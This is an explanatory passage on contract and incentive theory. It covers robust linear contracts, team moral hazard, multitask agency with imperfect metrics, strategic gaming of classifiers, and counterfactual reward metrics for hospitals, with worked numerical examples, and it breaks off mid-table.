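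Carroll's proof replaces any such rule with a linear one that is at least as good. In the example, a 90% share pays the same as the bonus when output is 0 or 10 and more at every other level, so the known action is worth 7 to the agent instead of 2.5. Under either rule the principal keeps at least a ninth as much as it pays the agent, so its guarantee rises from 0.28 to 0.78. Cutting the share to 44.7% then raises the guarantee to 3.06. For other rules, the linear replacement may include a lump sum, which the principal can drop without affecting the agent's choice. Some non-linear rules tie with the best share but none beats it, and if the known action can produce every possible output, only linear rules are optimal.

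Agents can't produce large amounts for nothing, but Carroll shows that a linear contract is still optimal when the principal knows a lower bound on the cost of producing any given expected output. Offering a menu of contracts like Laffont and Tirole's doesn't improve the guarantee. However, the model is unsuitable if the agent could gain a great deal from bad actions, such as stealing the output.

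Many principals hire a supplier that hires someone else to do the work. Walton and Carroll (2022), in *A General Framework for Robust Contracting Models*, find two conditions under which a linear contract is still best. Richness means that the supplier could always switch to a different distribution of results with the same expected output and higher expected pay. Responsiveness means that if a new contract pays more for everything the supplier might have done and less for something it would not have done, the supplier still does not do that thing. Both conditions hold when the supplier knows all of its worker's options, or when it knows more than the principal but fears that there are further options. If the supplier knows no more than the principal and also plans for the worst, responsiveness fails and a linear contract may not be best.

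Carroll's theorem covers only contracts that the principal chooses without randomising. *Randomization is Optimal in the Robust Principal-Agent Problem* (Kambhampati, 2022) shows that whenever the best single share is above zero, the principal can raise its guarantee by drawing the share at random. The agent sees the share before acting, but randomising still helps because the agent's options do not depend on the draw and no single set of options is the worst for every share.

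*Randomization and the Robustness of Linear Contracts* (Kambhampati, Peng and colleagues, 2025) derives the best lottery, which also uses only linear contracts. In the example, the lottery guarantees the principal about 4.39, the maximum of (10α − 2)/(−ln(1 − α)) over α. The principal draws a share between 0 and 0.56, with a 28% chance that it exceeds 0.447. The gain over a single share becomes arbitrarily large as the cost of the known action approaches its expected output. The gain disappears if the worst case can depend on the share drawn, so a principal who fears that should use Carroll's contract.

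### What a share costs a better-informed principal

A principal who knows every action available to the agent can often do better than by paying a share. *Simple versus Optimal Contracts* gives an example in which the agent can produce 1 at no cost or 3 at a cost of 4/3. A bonus of 4/3 for an output of 3 induces the better action and leaves the principal 5/3. A share also pays the agent for the 1 it would have produced anyway, so it has to reach two thirds to induce the same action, which leaves the principal only 1.

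With n actions, the best rule can earn the principal up to n times as much as the best share. The same limit applies when the benchmark is the total surplus, so with three actions the best share always earns the principal at least a third of it. The worst-case ratio also grows only with the logarithm of the range of expected outputs, and only with that of the range of costs. A very large loss therefore requires many actions whose outputs and costs both vary enormously. Having few possible outcomes does not limit the ratio, which can be arbitrarily large with only three outcomes.

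These are worst cases, and paying a share loses much less in the shop example. The best rule there pays the manager 3 when the profit is 7 and nothing otherwise, which leaves the chain 3.5, compared with 3 if it pays the manager a share of the profit.

The best rule can also pay the agent less for producing more. In an example with four actions, it pays 3.93 for an output of 5, 2.04 for 5.1 and nothing for 5.2, so a salesperson on this contract would hide orders. Such rules also depend on the exact probability of every outcome. If the principal knows only the cost and expected output of each action, Dütting, Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen prove that a share again gives the best guarantee. *Approximate Optimality of Linear Contracts Under Uncertainty* (2022) reaches a similar conclusion without assuming the worst case. The principal in that paper assigns probabilities to the agent's possible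 types, and a share is close to optimal if the type is uncertain enough.

### Several agents and one result

Suppose two people produce something together, and each can work at a cost of 3 or shirk. Each one who works adds 4 to the output, so both should work. If they split the output equally, each gets only 2 of the 4 they add by working, so both shirk. Each would need at least 75% of the output to be willing to work, so no split can motivate both, because their shares would have to add up to at least 150%.

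The principal can align both of them by paying each their marginal contribution, which is the total minus what it would have been without that person. The amount subtracted doesn't depend on the person's own effort, so it works like the fee for the shop. Each person puts in the effort and receives everything it adds. Paying a hospital for its total effect on patients follows the same principle, with the patients' untreated outcomes as the amount subtracted.

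If the principal sees only the total, it can pay each person the total minus 4. When both work, each receives 4 and the payments use up the output. When one shirks, the output is 4, neither receives anything, and someone outside the team has to take the 4 that remains. Payments can also exceed the output. If neither person can produce anything alone, each one's marginal contribution is the full 8, and the principal has to pay out 16 unless it charges them for joining.

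Holmström proved in 1982 that no rule that always divides a team's output exactly among its members can give all of them efficient incentives. In the example, either person could be responsible when output falls from 8 to 4. Deterring both from shirking requires that each lose at least 3 when this happens, or 6 in total, but under an exact division the pair loses only 4.

Border's *Moral hazard in teams* sets out the argument for the case where effort varies smoothly. At the efficient level, a member who reduces output by a small amount ε saves about ε in effort. Each of the n members must therefore lose about ε when output falls by ε, but if the members' shares add up exactly to output, the whole team loses only ε.

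An outside owner who keeps what is left over can solve the problem for risk-neutral members. Rasmusen (1987) shows in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams* that this solution generally fails when members are risk-averse. The most effective balanced contract for such a team is a "massacre", which punishes all but one member when output is low. Better measurement also helps. *Joint Production in Teams* shows that a balanced and efficient scheme almost always exists if output has enough separate dimensions. Two dimensions are enough for a team of five with one kind of effort each, while a team of two needs three.

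### Learning the contract by repeated trial

A principal who knows too little to calculate a contract can offer one, observe the result and adjust. The usual measure of success is cumulative regret, which is the total profit lost compared with offering the best single contract in every round. According to the survey by Dütting and colleagues, a principal that learns the best share over T rounds can keep its cumulative regret to roughly T^(2/3). The average regret per round then falls to about a tenth when the number of rounds rises a thousandfold.

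Learning the best general payment rule is far slower than learning the best share. With ten possible outcomes, it takes a trillion times as many rounds to reduce even the theoretical lower bound on the average loss to a tenth of its value. If the share is set slightly too high, the principal pays only a small excess, but a small error in a general rule can lead the agent to choose a much worse action.

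These results assume that each agent responds only to the current round's contract. An agent who hopes for future work also considers how today's result will affect its chances. Evaluating another policy using what the agents produced under the current one is then misleading, because they would have behaved differently. Policy regret accounts for this by comparing the principal's result with what it would have obtained if the agents had been responding to the other policy.

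*Repeated Contracting with Multiple Non-Myopic Agents* (Collina, Gupta and Roth, 2024) illustrates the idea with a college endowment that picks one of several fund managers, or an index fund, in every round. The benchmark is what the endowment would have earned by guaranteeing the best manager a contract for every round. The paper proves that the average shortfall against this benchmark shrinks towards zero if the endowment uses a suitable learning rule under which a better result never lowers a manager's chance of future selection. Competition makes the managers work at least as hard as they would with a guaranteed contract. The result holds for equilibria in which managers don't react to one another's past actions, and the paper proves that such an equilibrium exists.

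A manager paid a share of the return above the index fund would owe money after underperforming it, which limited liability rules out. Collina and colleagues therefore have the endowment keep a running total for each manager, settle it at the end and forgive any debt. Forgiving debts could encourage managers to slack, but a stricter learning rule keeps the debts small. It ensures that the endowment would have gained almost nothing by replacing any one manager with the index fund in all the rounds that manager worked, whereas replacing a manager deep in debt would have gained it a lot.

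Welfare regret counts the agent's payoff as well as the principal's. *Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning* (Helou, 2026) defines it as the gap between the highest joint payoff the two could achieve and the one they do achieve, added up over all rounds. Payments between them cancel out. The principal first searches for the smallest payment that makes the agent choose each action in each situation, then learns which actions are worth inducing at those prices. Because each payment matches what the agent gives up, the principal bears the full consequences of the choice.

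Helou proves that the average welfare regret goes to zero if the agent learns well enough and every situation comes up often enough. In a simulation with a polluting agent, even a flat subsidy for the cleaner action raised joint welfare. But the principal in Helou's model sees each action and pays for it directly, so the theorem does not cover hidden effort like the shop manager's.

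## Metrics that cover only part of what the principal wants

Paying an agent a share of the profit aligns the agent with a principal who wants profit, because accountants can measure profit. A school that wants its pupils to master basic skills and reason well has no comparable measure of what it wants. Its standardized test covers the basic skills but misses most of the reasoning. A simple model shows how much the school loses if it pays teachers by test scores.

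A teacher puts effort a = (a₁, a₂) into two tasks, with a₁ going to basic skills and a₂ to reasoning. The result is worth f·a = f₁a₁ + f₂a₂ to the school, where f₁ and f₂ are the values of a unit of effort on each task. The metric records g·a = g₁a₁ + g₂a₂. Effort costs the teacher ½|a|² = ½(a₁² + a₂²), and the school pays a salary plus b for each point on the metric.

The teacher maximises b(g·a) − ½|a|², and the best response is a = bg. The rate b controls how hard the teacher works but not how they divide their effort, which always follows g. Since the salary can split the gains in any way, the school wants the largest surplus, V(a) = f·a − ½|a|². Completing the square gives

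V(a) = ½|f|² − ½|f − a|².

The ideal effort is therefore f, and regret is half the squared distance between f and what the teacher actually does. As b varies, bg moves along a straight line through the origin. The school can do no better than the point on that line nearest to f, which has

b = f·g/|g|² and regret = ½|f|² sin²θ,

where θ is the angle between f and g.

Suppose both tasks matter equally, so f = (1, 1), and the test covers only basic skills, so g = (1, 0). Ideally, the teacher would put one unit of effort into each task, for a surplus of 1. The best rate is b = 1, which induces the effort (1, 0) and a surplus of ½. The angle between f and g is 45°, and half the possible surplus is lost. If the school doubles the rate, the teacher drills basic skills twice as hard and the surplus falls to zero, the same as if the school paid nothing for scores.

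A metric can also reward tasks the principal doesn't value. Suppose the school values only basic skills, but test-taking tricks raise scores just as well, so that f = (1, 0) and g = (1, 1). The best rate is now ½. The teacher spends half of their effort on tricks, and the surplus is ¼ instead of the ½ that was possible. The angle between f and g is again 45°, so the school loses the same fraction of the surplus by rewarding a worthless task as by leaving out a valuable one. The loss is small when the angle is small. It is 3% of the surplus at 10° and a quarter at 30°.

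### A metric that is right on average

The economist George Baker had reached a similar result in 1992 with a worker who does one job under changing conditions. *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, Gibbons and Murphy, 1993) restates his model. Each day the worker learns μ, the effect of effort on the metric relative to its effect on the firm's value. The average of μ is 1, so the metric is unbiased. Even so, the best bonus is only 1/(1 + var μ) of the value of a success, and the surplus is the same fraction of the ideal.

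For example, a car mechanic's bonus might depend on repair sales. Customers are trusting on half of all days, when μ is 2, and wary on the rest, when μ is 0. The variance of μ is 1, so the best bonus is half the full rate, and half of the surplus is lost. At the full rate, all of the surplus is lost, because the mechanic works too hard for trusting customers and not at all for wary ones. If effort on each kind of day counts as a separate task, this is the same problem as the school's, with f = (1, 1) and g = (2, 0).

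Sears paid its mechanics on the profits from repairs that customers authorised. The mechanics talked customers into unnecessary work, and the company abolished the plan in 1992 as California officials were preparing to close its repair business statewide. At Heinz, division managers received bonuses only if earnings rose from the previous year, so they shifted the timing of shipments and paid in advance for services they had not yet received. Baker and his co-authors argue that the fault at both companies lay in tying pay to the wrong measure, not in performance pay itself.

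### Noise and aim

Test scores also depend on luck. Let σ² be the variance of the noise in the metric and r the teacher's aversion to risk. The school has to compensate the teacher for an uncertain income, which costs ½rb²σ². The best rate falls to

b = f·g/(|g|² + rσ²),

and the surplus becomes

½|f|² × cos²θ × |g|²/(|g|² + rσ²).

The accounting researchers Feltham and Xie derived this surplus in 1994. *Performance measure congruity in linear agency models with interactive tasks* (Budde, 2006) splits it into the three factors shown here: the ideal surplus, the share that remains after poor aim and the share that remains after noise. *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, 2002) likewise describes a metric by two parameters, distortion and risk.

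The school's precise but narrow test yields a surplus of ½. A noisy assessment that covers both tasks equally, with g = (1, 1) and rσ² = 1, has a best rate of ⅔ and yields a surplus of ⅔. The assessment remains better until rσ² reaches 2. The school can respond to noise in the assessment by lowering the rate and accepting less effort of the right kind, but no rate will correct the mix of effort that the test induces.

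The formula also predicts weaker incentives where results are noisier, other things being equal, but the evidence for this is poor. According to *The Tenuous Trade-Off between Risk and Incentives* (2002), research has not found a convincing relationship between performance pay and measured uncertainty, and in a range of occupations the two rise together.

The angle is reliable only if effort on one task does not make the others harder or easier and all tasks are equally hard. Budde gives an example in which the principal values only one of two tasks, but work on either makes the other easier. One metric records only the valuable task, while the other records both equally and has twice the variance. Before accounting for noise, the broader metric captures three quarters of the possible surplus, rather than the half the angle predicts, because the effort it draws into the worthless task makes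 the valuable one easier. It also draws a stronger response relative to its noise, and it is the better metric if r is above 2, even though the narrower one is perfectly aligned with what the principal values.

### Tasks that compete for attention

More often, work on one task makes another harder, since both take time. In the first example, the test displaced no unpaid work on reasoning because the teacher did none, but real teachers do a lot of it. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, study what happens to this unpaid work when the school starts to pay for the task it can measure.

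Let B₁ and B₂ be the value to the school of a little more effort on basic skills and on reasoning. C₁₁ and C₂₂ measure how fast the marginal cost of each task rises with effort on that task, and C₁₂ measures how far effort on one raises the marginal cost of the other. If the school can measure only basic skills, the best rate is

b₁ = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / [1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)].

The ratio C₁₂/C₂₂ is how much effort the teacher withdraws from reasoning for each extra unit they put into basic skills. The numerator is therefore the value of that extra unit minus the value of the reasoning it displaces. The denominator adjusts for risk and equals 1 if the test is free of noise.

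Suppose the test is free of noise, and each unit of effort on basic skills is worth 1 and displaces half a unit of reasoning. If reasoning is also worth 1, the best rate is ½. If reasoning is worth 2, the best rate is zero, even though the test measures basic skills perfectly and basic skills are valuable. If reasoning is worth 3, the school would ideally pay teachers to lower test scores. Teachers could do that without effort, so in practice zero is the lowest useful rate.

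The unmeasured task is a reason to pay less for the measured one if C₁₂ is positive and more if it is negative. C₁₂ is negative if, for example, preparing a lesson on fractions makes it easier to teach reasoning. With C₁₂/C₂₂ = −½ and both tasks worth 1, the best rate is 1.5, so the school should pay more for basic skills than they are worth. This result depends on the teacher's costs. Even if basic skills and reasoning reinforce each other in pupils, that has no separate effect on the rate, because the teacher is not paid for it.

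Holmstrom and Milgrom also consider an agent who cares only about total time worked, not how it is divided, such as a builder renovating a house. The client can measure whether the job finishes on time, but not the builder's care, without which the job is worthless. The builder is happy to work a certain number of hours unpaid and needs an incentive only beyond that. Under a fixed fee, the builder divides those hours as the client wishes. With any bonus for speed, however small, the builder puts all of the hours into speed and none into care. The best contract is therefore a fixed fee, even if the builder is indifferent to risk.

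This fits the fact that home renovation contracts rarely include bonuses for timely completion. Such bonuses are common in commercial construction, where the work is more standardized and buyers can specify and monitor its quality. Holmstrom and Milgrom acknowledge that the bonuses may also be rare in renovation because homeowners often change the design halfway through, which would void the clause. The result for the builder is also fragile, because it requires an indifferent agent to do what the principal prefers. A builder who slightly preferred fast work would neglect the details even under a fixed fee.

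### Changing the job instead of the pay

If paying for a measured task draws effort away from an unmeasured one, the principal can change the agent's other incentives. For example, paying a courier per delivery encourages them to drive the company's van hard. The company cannot easily measure the wear, so a fixed wage may be best. A courier who owns the van bears the cost of wear, and needs strong pay per delivery to keep them from being too careful with it. Ownership suits couriers who can tolerate risk and vans with a predictable resale value.

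The fast-food industry shows a similar contrast. When Holmstrom and Milgrom wrote, chains such as McDonald's and Burger King owned about 30% of their restaurants and franchised the rest. Franchisees paid royalties of at most 10% of sales and kept the rest. Managers of company-owned restaurants typically received no explicit incentive pay, although the restaurants were otherwise very similar. A franchisee also owns the long-term value of the business, so strong incentives to sell today are less dangerous.

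Erin Anderson and David Schmittlein tested a related prediction on makers of electronic components. When a salesperson's individual results are hard to measure, the theory predicts that firms will employ salespeople directly and pay lower commissions. Many of the component makers employed their own salespeople in some districts and used independent representatives in others, which allowed a comparison within one industry. Measurement difficulty, caused by team selling or costly record-keeping, was the best predictor of an in-house sales force. The need for specific training, which a rival theory emphasised, was not significant. However, the firms chose these arrangements themselves, so the comparison doesn't show what would happen if one of them changed its pay. It also doesn't separate two possible reasons for employing salespeople, to protect customers' goodwill and to stop salespeople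 from selling other manufacturers' products.

Rules against outside activities can partly replace a commission. Suppose an hour of selling is worth £10 to a firm, and a salesperson gets a benefit of £(12t − 2t²) from t hours of personal business during the day. On a commission worth £10 an hour, they spend half an hour on personal business for a benefit of £5.50, while the firm's sales fall by £5, so the firm should allow it. On a commission worth £4 an hour, they have less to lose by not selling, so they spend two hours on it for a benefit of £16, while sales fall by £20. The firm should then ban it. Holmstrom and Milgrom use this reasoning to explain bureaucracies, where performance is hard to measure, so incentive pay has to be weak and detailed rules take its place.

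An employer with several workers can also divide the tasks among them. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that two identical workers should have different jobs, one with the tasks that are easiest to measure and the other with the hardest. The worker with the measurable tasks should have stronger incentives and work harder. No task should be the responsibility of both, since the employer would then have to compensate each of them for the same noise. A school could have one teacher for basic skills, paid by scores, and another for reasoning, on a fixed salary. But an employer can't divide speed and care between two factory workers, because each worker can always trade care for speed.

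### Adding metrics

With two metrics, the agent's effort is b₁g + b₂h, where h records the effect of each task on the additional metric. The principal can now induce any effort on a plane instead of a line, so a metric that is useless by itself can be valuable alongside another. In the earlier example, the school values only basic skills, but test-taking tricks also raise scores. Suppose the school can measure the tricks, perhaps by comparing scores with those on an unfamiliar test. That measure has h = (0, 1), at a right angle to f, so the best rate on it alone is zero. But paying 1 for each point on the test and deducting 1 for each point gained by tricks induces exactly the right effort, and regret falls from ¼ to zero.

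*Performance Measure Properties and Incentives* (2004) examines the contracts of car-dealership managers, using two indicators of a metric's risk, two of its distortion and one of how easily a manager could manipulate it. Dealerships appeared to base the main bonus on the metric that did best on these properties, and to use other metrics to balance the manager's incentives across tasks. But each additional metric adds its own noise, and an agent usually has more ways to act than the principal has metrics.

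Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, work out when a set of metrics is enough to induce the division of effort an evaluator wants, such as all of it on studying. The agent spreads a fixed budget of effort over several actions. The evaluator sees only features, such as test and homework scores, and combines them into a final score that rises as the features improve. Each feature depends on a weighted sum of the efforts that affect it, possibly with diminishing returns.

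Suppose an hour of studying adds 3 points to a student's test score and 3 to their homework score. An hour of preparing to cheat adds 5 points to the test score alone, and an hour of copying answers adds 5 to the homework score alone. A grade based only on the test rewards cheating, and one based only on homework rewards copying. If the two count equally, an hour of studying adds 3 points to the grade and an hour of either form of dishonesty adds 2.5. Studying is the best choice as long as the test counts for between 40% and 60% of the grade. Combining the metrics therefore works even though students can easily game either one alone, because studying improves both scores and each form of dishonesty improves only one.

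Now suppose cheating and copying each add 7 points per hour. A student who spends half an hour cheating and half an hour copying gains 3.5 points on both features, against 3 from an hour of studying. Any grade that rises with both scores will reward the switch, so no choice of weights can help. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that a weighted sum can induce the desired effort whenever the agent can't convert it into other effort that improves the features. More complicated rules that rise with the features have no advantage, because whenever one induces the desired effort, some weighted sum does too. If no weights work, the evaluator needs a new feature or a way to make dishonesty less productive.

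The theorem assumes that students know how the score works and how their actions affect it. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) studies people who may not fully understand either, and who want to pass a threshold with reasonably high probability rather than raise their score without limit.

### Subjective judgement

Supervisors often notice things that a formula doesn't measure. Lincoln Electric, a welding equipment maker famous for its piece rates, also paid bonuses based on managers' assessments of cooperation, innovation and dependability. In a typical year these bonuses made up half of a worker's pay. Investment banks likewise decided much of a trader's pay by judgement, although they could measure trading results daily.

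A court can't enforce a promise to reward good judgement or cooperation, so workers can rely on it only if keeping it is in the firm's interest. Baker and colleagues model the firm's temptation to claim that the work was poor and withhold the bonus. Suppose the bonus scheme earns the firm £500 a year more than formula pay alone would, and the firm discounts the future at 10% a year. If the firm cheats, workers stop believing its promises and it loses £500 a year from then on, a loss worth £5,000 today, so it can credibly promise a bonus of up to £5,000.

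A better objective metric can reduce the subjective bonus that the firm can credibly promise. If it raises the profit from formula pay so much that the bonus scheme adds only £100 a year, the largest credible bonus falls to £1,000. If the metric is close enough to perfect, no subjective bonus is credible at all. But when formula pay is a poor fallback, a better metric can make the whole relationship more valuable, so the firm has more to lose by breaking its word and can promise a larger bonus.

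### Keeping the weights uncertain

Jeremy Bentham argued in 1830 that candidates who cannot predict which topics an examination will cover have to study all of them. In *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018) ask when the same kind of unpredictability works for pay. Their agent has two tasks, and the principal wants a balance of both. The agent finds one task λ times as burdensome as the other, but only the agent knows which.

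If the school publishes the same rate for both tasks, each teacher does only the task they find easier. If λ is 1.2, the school has to pay 20% more for reasoning to get both tasks from a teacher who finds reasoning harder. But that contract is even more attractive to a teacher who finds reasoning easier, and that teacher will take it and teach only reasoning. Ederer and colleagues prove that no menu of published linear contracts can get both types of teacher to work on both tasks.

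The alternative is to announce that a coin toss, made after the work is done, will decide which task counts. Suppose the chosen task pays a rate β and the other pays nothing. A risk-averse teacher who neglects either task is gambling on the coin, so they insure themselves by doing some of both. If they do both tasks, the gap between their efforts is

(ln λ)/(rβ).

With λ = 1.2, r = 1 and β = 2, the teacher puts an effort of 0.46 into the easier task and 0.37 into the harder one. A teacher with a twentieth of that risk aversion would do only the easier task, because the risk would hardly matter to them. The school can reduce the risk by also paying something for the task the toss doesn't select, but this weakens the teacher's reason to balance effort between the two tasks.

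Using a coin toss is safer than hiding the rule. Kleinberg and Raghavan point out that people can work out a secret rule from the decisions it produces, and that until they do, insiders have an unfair advantage. Everyone can know about the coin toss in advance, as long as nobody can predict the result.

The school still has to pay teachers for bearing the added risk, which is often too expensive. Ederer and colleagues show that a published contract is better than the coin toss if the principal knows which task the agent prefers, if the agent is not risk-averse enough to do both tasks, or if the principal's desire for balance is weaker than the agent's preference for one task. The coin toss is better than every published linear contract if, for example, the principal wants balance strongly enough and the agent's preference is slight but hidden. In that case the principal does almost as well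 as if it knew the preference. A sufficiently complicated published contract could give the same incentives for less money, but the principal would have to design it and the agent would have to understand it.

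## Rewarding average outcomes, average effects or total effects

A hospital's survival rate can mislead even if it counts every death among its patients, because the hospital chooses whom to treat. The hospital can raise the rate by operating only on people who are likely to survive, including some who would do better without the operation. In *On Counterfactual Metrics for Social Welfare*, the published version of their hospital study, Wang, Bates and colleagues (2024) work out which scores avoid this problem.

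### Two outcomes for every patient

Let Y(1) be a patient's outcome if the hospital treats them and Y(0) their outcome if it doesn't. Statisticians call these the patient's potential outcomes, and they call the difference, Y(1) − Y(0), the treatment effect. A good decision leads to a better outcome than the alternative would have, but as Koch and Imai (2025) point out in *Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss*, only one of the two outcomes ever happens.

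For patients of kind x, write μ₁(x) and μ₀(x) for the average treated and untreated outcomes, and τ(x) = μ₁(x) − μ₀(x) for the average effect. The hospital treats these patients with probability π(x). The regulator cares about everyone who arrives, treated or not, so the value of a policy per patient is

V(π) = E[μ₀(X)] + E[π(X)τ(X)].

The first term is how patients would fare if the hospital treated nobody, and the second is what treatment adds. We assume for now that the hospital and the regulator know the same things about each patient.

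The regulator could base the reward on the treated patients' outcomes or on their treatment effects, and could average or add them up.

| Reward | Formula | Whom the hospital treats |
|---|---|---|
| Average treated outcome | E[πμ₁]/E[π] | Only those with the highest μ₁ |
| Total treated outcome | E[πμ₁] | Everyone with μ₁ above zero |
| Average effect on the treated | E[πτ]/E[π] | Only those with the highest τ |
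| Total effect | E[πτ] | Everyone with τ above zero |

The last column assumes that the hospital can treat as many or as few patients as it likes. An average can't exceed its largest component, so treating anyone who contributes less than the maximum lowers the score. A total rises with every patient who contributes a positive amount, so the hospital treats all of them.

### Three groups of patients

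Suppose a hospital sees equal numbers of mild, moderate and severe cases, with these invented survival rates.

| Group | Survival if untreated | Survival if treated | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 0.97 | 0.95 | −0.02 |
| Moderate | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| Severe | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

The best policy is to treat the moderate and severe cases but not the mild ones. Overall survival is then 0.807, compared with 0.623 if the hospital treats nobody.

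| Reward | Groups treated | Overall survival | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average treated outcome | Mild | 0.617 | 0.19 |
| Average effect on the treated | Severe | 0.757 | 0.05 |
| Total treated outcome | All three | 0.800 | 0.007 |
| Total effect | Moderate and severe | 0.807 | 0 |

With 300 patients, these regrets amount to 57, 15, 2 and 0 avoidable deaths. The hospital with the best survival rate among its treated patients does worse than one that treats no one, because it treats only the people whom treatment harms. American states that published surgeons' death rates gave surgeons a similar incentive to avoid sicker patients.

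Rewarding the average effect leads the hospital to treat patients who benefit, but too few of them. Treating a moderate case would save 0.15 lives on average, but it would lower the hospital's score below 0.40.

The total treated outcome does surprisingly well here, but only because the hospital has room for everyone. If the hospital can treat only a third of its patients, rewarding this total leads it to choose the mild ones, who survive most often, and regret rises to 0.14. Rewarding the total effect leads it to choose the severe ones, the best choice at that capacity.

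The table also assumes that the hospital treats everyone in its preferred group. Under either average, it would score just as well by treating one such patient and sending the rest home. A hospital rewarded on its average effect could treat a single severe case and score 0.40, with a regret of almost 0.183. A regulator who uses an average should at least require a minimum number of treatments.

### How large the regret can become

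The regret from rewarding average outcomes has no upper limit. To see why, measure outcomes in years of life. A fraction p of patients live 2 years if treated and 1 + β years if not, where β is greater than 1. Everyone else lives 1 year if treated and dies at once if not. The hospital treats only the first group, because 2 is more than 1. It should treat only the second. Its choice costs the first group β − 1 years each and the second group 1 year each, so regret is

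p(β − 1) + (1 − p) = 1 − 2p + pβ.

If half of the patients are in the first group and β is 40, regret is 20 years of life per patient. Regret grows without limit as β rises, while the score stays at 2. Survival rates lie between 0 and 1, so regret measured in survival can't exceed 1. It can come arbitrarily close to 1 if a handful of patients survive with or without treatment, and nearly everyone else almost always survives with it and never without it.

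The average effect has a ceiling on its regret. Suppose the hospital treats a fraction m of patients with an average effect of a, while the best policy treats a fraction m\* with an average effect of a\*. The hospital chose the highest average available, so a\* is at most a. Regret is therefore

m\*a\* − ma ≤ (m\* − m)a.

In the life-years example, nobody gains more than 1 year from treatment, so regret can't exceed 1 year, however large β is, but it can get close. If 1% of patients gain slightly over a year and the rest gain exactly one, the hospital treats only the 1% and regret is 0.99 years.

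As long as a isn't negative, the right-hand side of the inequality is zero or less whenever m is at least m\*, so the hospital can only cause regret by treating too few people. If the regulator fixes the number of treatments in advance, dividing by that number makes no difference, and the average effect works as well as the total. In the three-group example, a hospital that has to treat two thirds of its patients chooses the severe and moderate cases under the average effect, and regret is zero. Under the average treated outcome, it chooses the mild and moderate cases, and regret is 0.14.

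The total-effect reward, E[πτ], equals V(π) minus E[μ₀(X)]. The hospital can't change E[μ₀(X)], which is how patients would fare without it, so anything that raises the reward raises V by the same amount. This holds for any feasible set, so the regulator doesn't need to know how many beds or surgeons the hospital has. The reward is the same marginal contribution that aligned the two team members earlier, applied to a hospital and its patients. A large hospital will have a larger total than a small one, which affects rankings but not how either hospital chooses its patients.

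### Why treated patients are not enough

Calculating the total effect requires untreated outcomes, which a hospital's treatment records don't contain. Wang and colleagues prove that no reward calculated only from treated patients induces the best policy in every situation.

In a two-city example, moderate patients in both cities survive 85% of the time if treated. Without treatment, 70% would survive in the first city and 95% in the second, so the hospital should treat them only in the first. However, any given policy produces the same treatment records in both cities, so any formula applied to those records gives the same reward in both. The hospital therefore has the same best response in both, which is wrong in at least one. Even if the formula got the hospital to treat some fraction of moderate patients, regret would be at least 0.02 in one of the cities. The regulator could avoid this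 only if the hospital were indifferent and happened to choose well.

More elaborate statistics on treated patients don't help, because the records are identical. The regulator needs information from outside those records. It could, for example, follow every patient who arrives, including those the hospital turns away. Survival among all of them is V itself, so rewarding it would remove the need for a counterfactual. This works for a health system responsible for a whole district, but it's harder for a hospital that can influence who arrives, or whose rejected patients disappear from its records.

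### Estimating the untreated outcome

Suppose the regulator instead has an estimate of μ₀ for each kind of patient and pays the hospital, for every patient it treats, the actual outcome minus that estimate. If the estimate is unbiased and the hospital can't influence it, the expected reward is the total effect, and a hospital that maximises its expected reward makes the right choice.

The control group of a randomised trial is the most obvious source of data on how patients fare without the treatment, provided its patients resemble the hospital's. The regulator could also use records from before the treatment existed, if nothing else has changed since. Untreated patients elsewhere are another option, though they may differ from treated patients in unrecorded ways. Using the hospital's own untreated patients is riskier, because the hospital chose whom to treat.

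The regulator only needs averages. If 70 of every 100 moderate patients survive untreated and 85 survive treated, the treatment may have saved 15 people and harmed none, or saved 30 and killed 15 others. A trial can't distinguish these cases, but both have the same total effect. A regulator who considered killing a patient worse than failing to save one would need to know which was true.

A hospital can exploit an estimate that is right on average if it can see the estimate's error before acting. Suppose a trial's estimate of untreated survival for mild cases happens to be 0.94 when the true value is 0.97, and the regulator publishes that figure. The hospital now earns 0.01 on average for each mild patient it treats, so it treats them all. In general, if the estimate of μ₀ is too low by δ, the hospital's reward for treating each such patient is too high by δ, so it will treat them even when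 treatment is harmful, as long as the harm is less than δ.

Investors in a preschool programme in Utah may have gained from an error of this kind. The programme aimed to keep 109 "at-risk" children out of special education, and Goldman Sachs reported a payout of $260,000. According to Philanthropy Impact, a British organisation that promotes giving and social investment, critics objected that the programme's 99% success rate was based on the faulty assumption that the children would otherwise have needed special education, when there was little evidence that many of them would have.

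A real comparison group is better than an assumption, but it can also be biased. In Peterborough, investors financed a programme to reduce reoffending by released prisoners, and evaluators matched its participants with similar prisoners elsewhere. An article from Philanthropy Impact points out that the police database used for matching recorded criminal history but couldn't identify people with mental health problems or a history of heroin use. It also couldn't capture attitude or resilience, which may matter more.

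Statisticians call this problem confounding, where treated and untreated people differ in ways that also affect their outcomes. *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources* (2024) uses five datasets to measure how much welfare a planner with a limited budget loses to it. With accurate estimates, treating the people who would benefit most always produced significantly more total welfare than treating those at highest risk. This advantage shrank with more confounding. Even so, risk isn't a reliable substitute for the effect, because the relationship between the two varied across datasets. A regulator therefore can't assume that the sickest patients always gain the most from treatment, as the severe patients do in the example above.

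A bad estimate can also cause trouble after the agent has acted, because the parties' money depends on it. Energy Innovation, an American energy policy think tank, uses California's Risk-Reward Incentive Mechanism for utilities as a cautionary case. It concludes that counterfactuals can help adjust a reward but can also lead to unfair outcomes and unnecessary regulatory conflict.

### Costs, payments and other patients

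The zero-regret result assumes that the hospital cares only about the reward. Suppose it also makes £3,000 on each mild patient it treats, breaks even on moderate ones and loses £50,000 on each severe one. The regulator doesn't know these figures. It measures the total effect perfectly and pays £100,000 for each additional survivor.

| Group | Reward per patient | Profit on treatment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
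| Mild | −£2,000 | £3,000 | £1,000 |
| Moderate | £15,000 | £0 | £15,000 |
| Severe | £40,000 | −£50,000 | −£10,000 |

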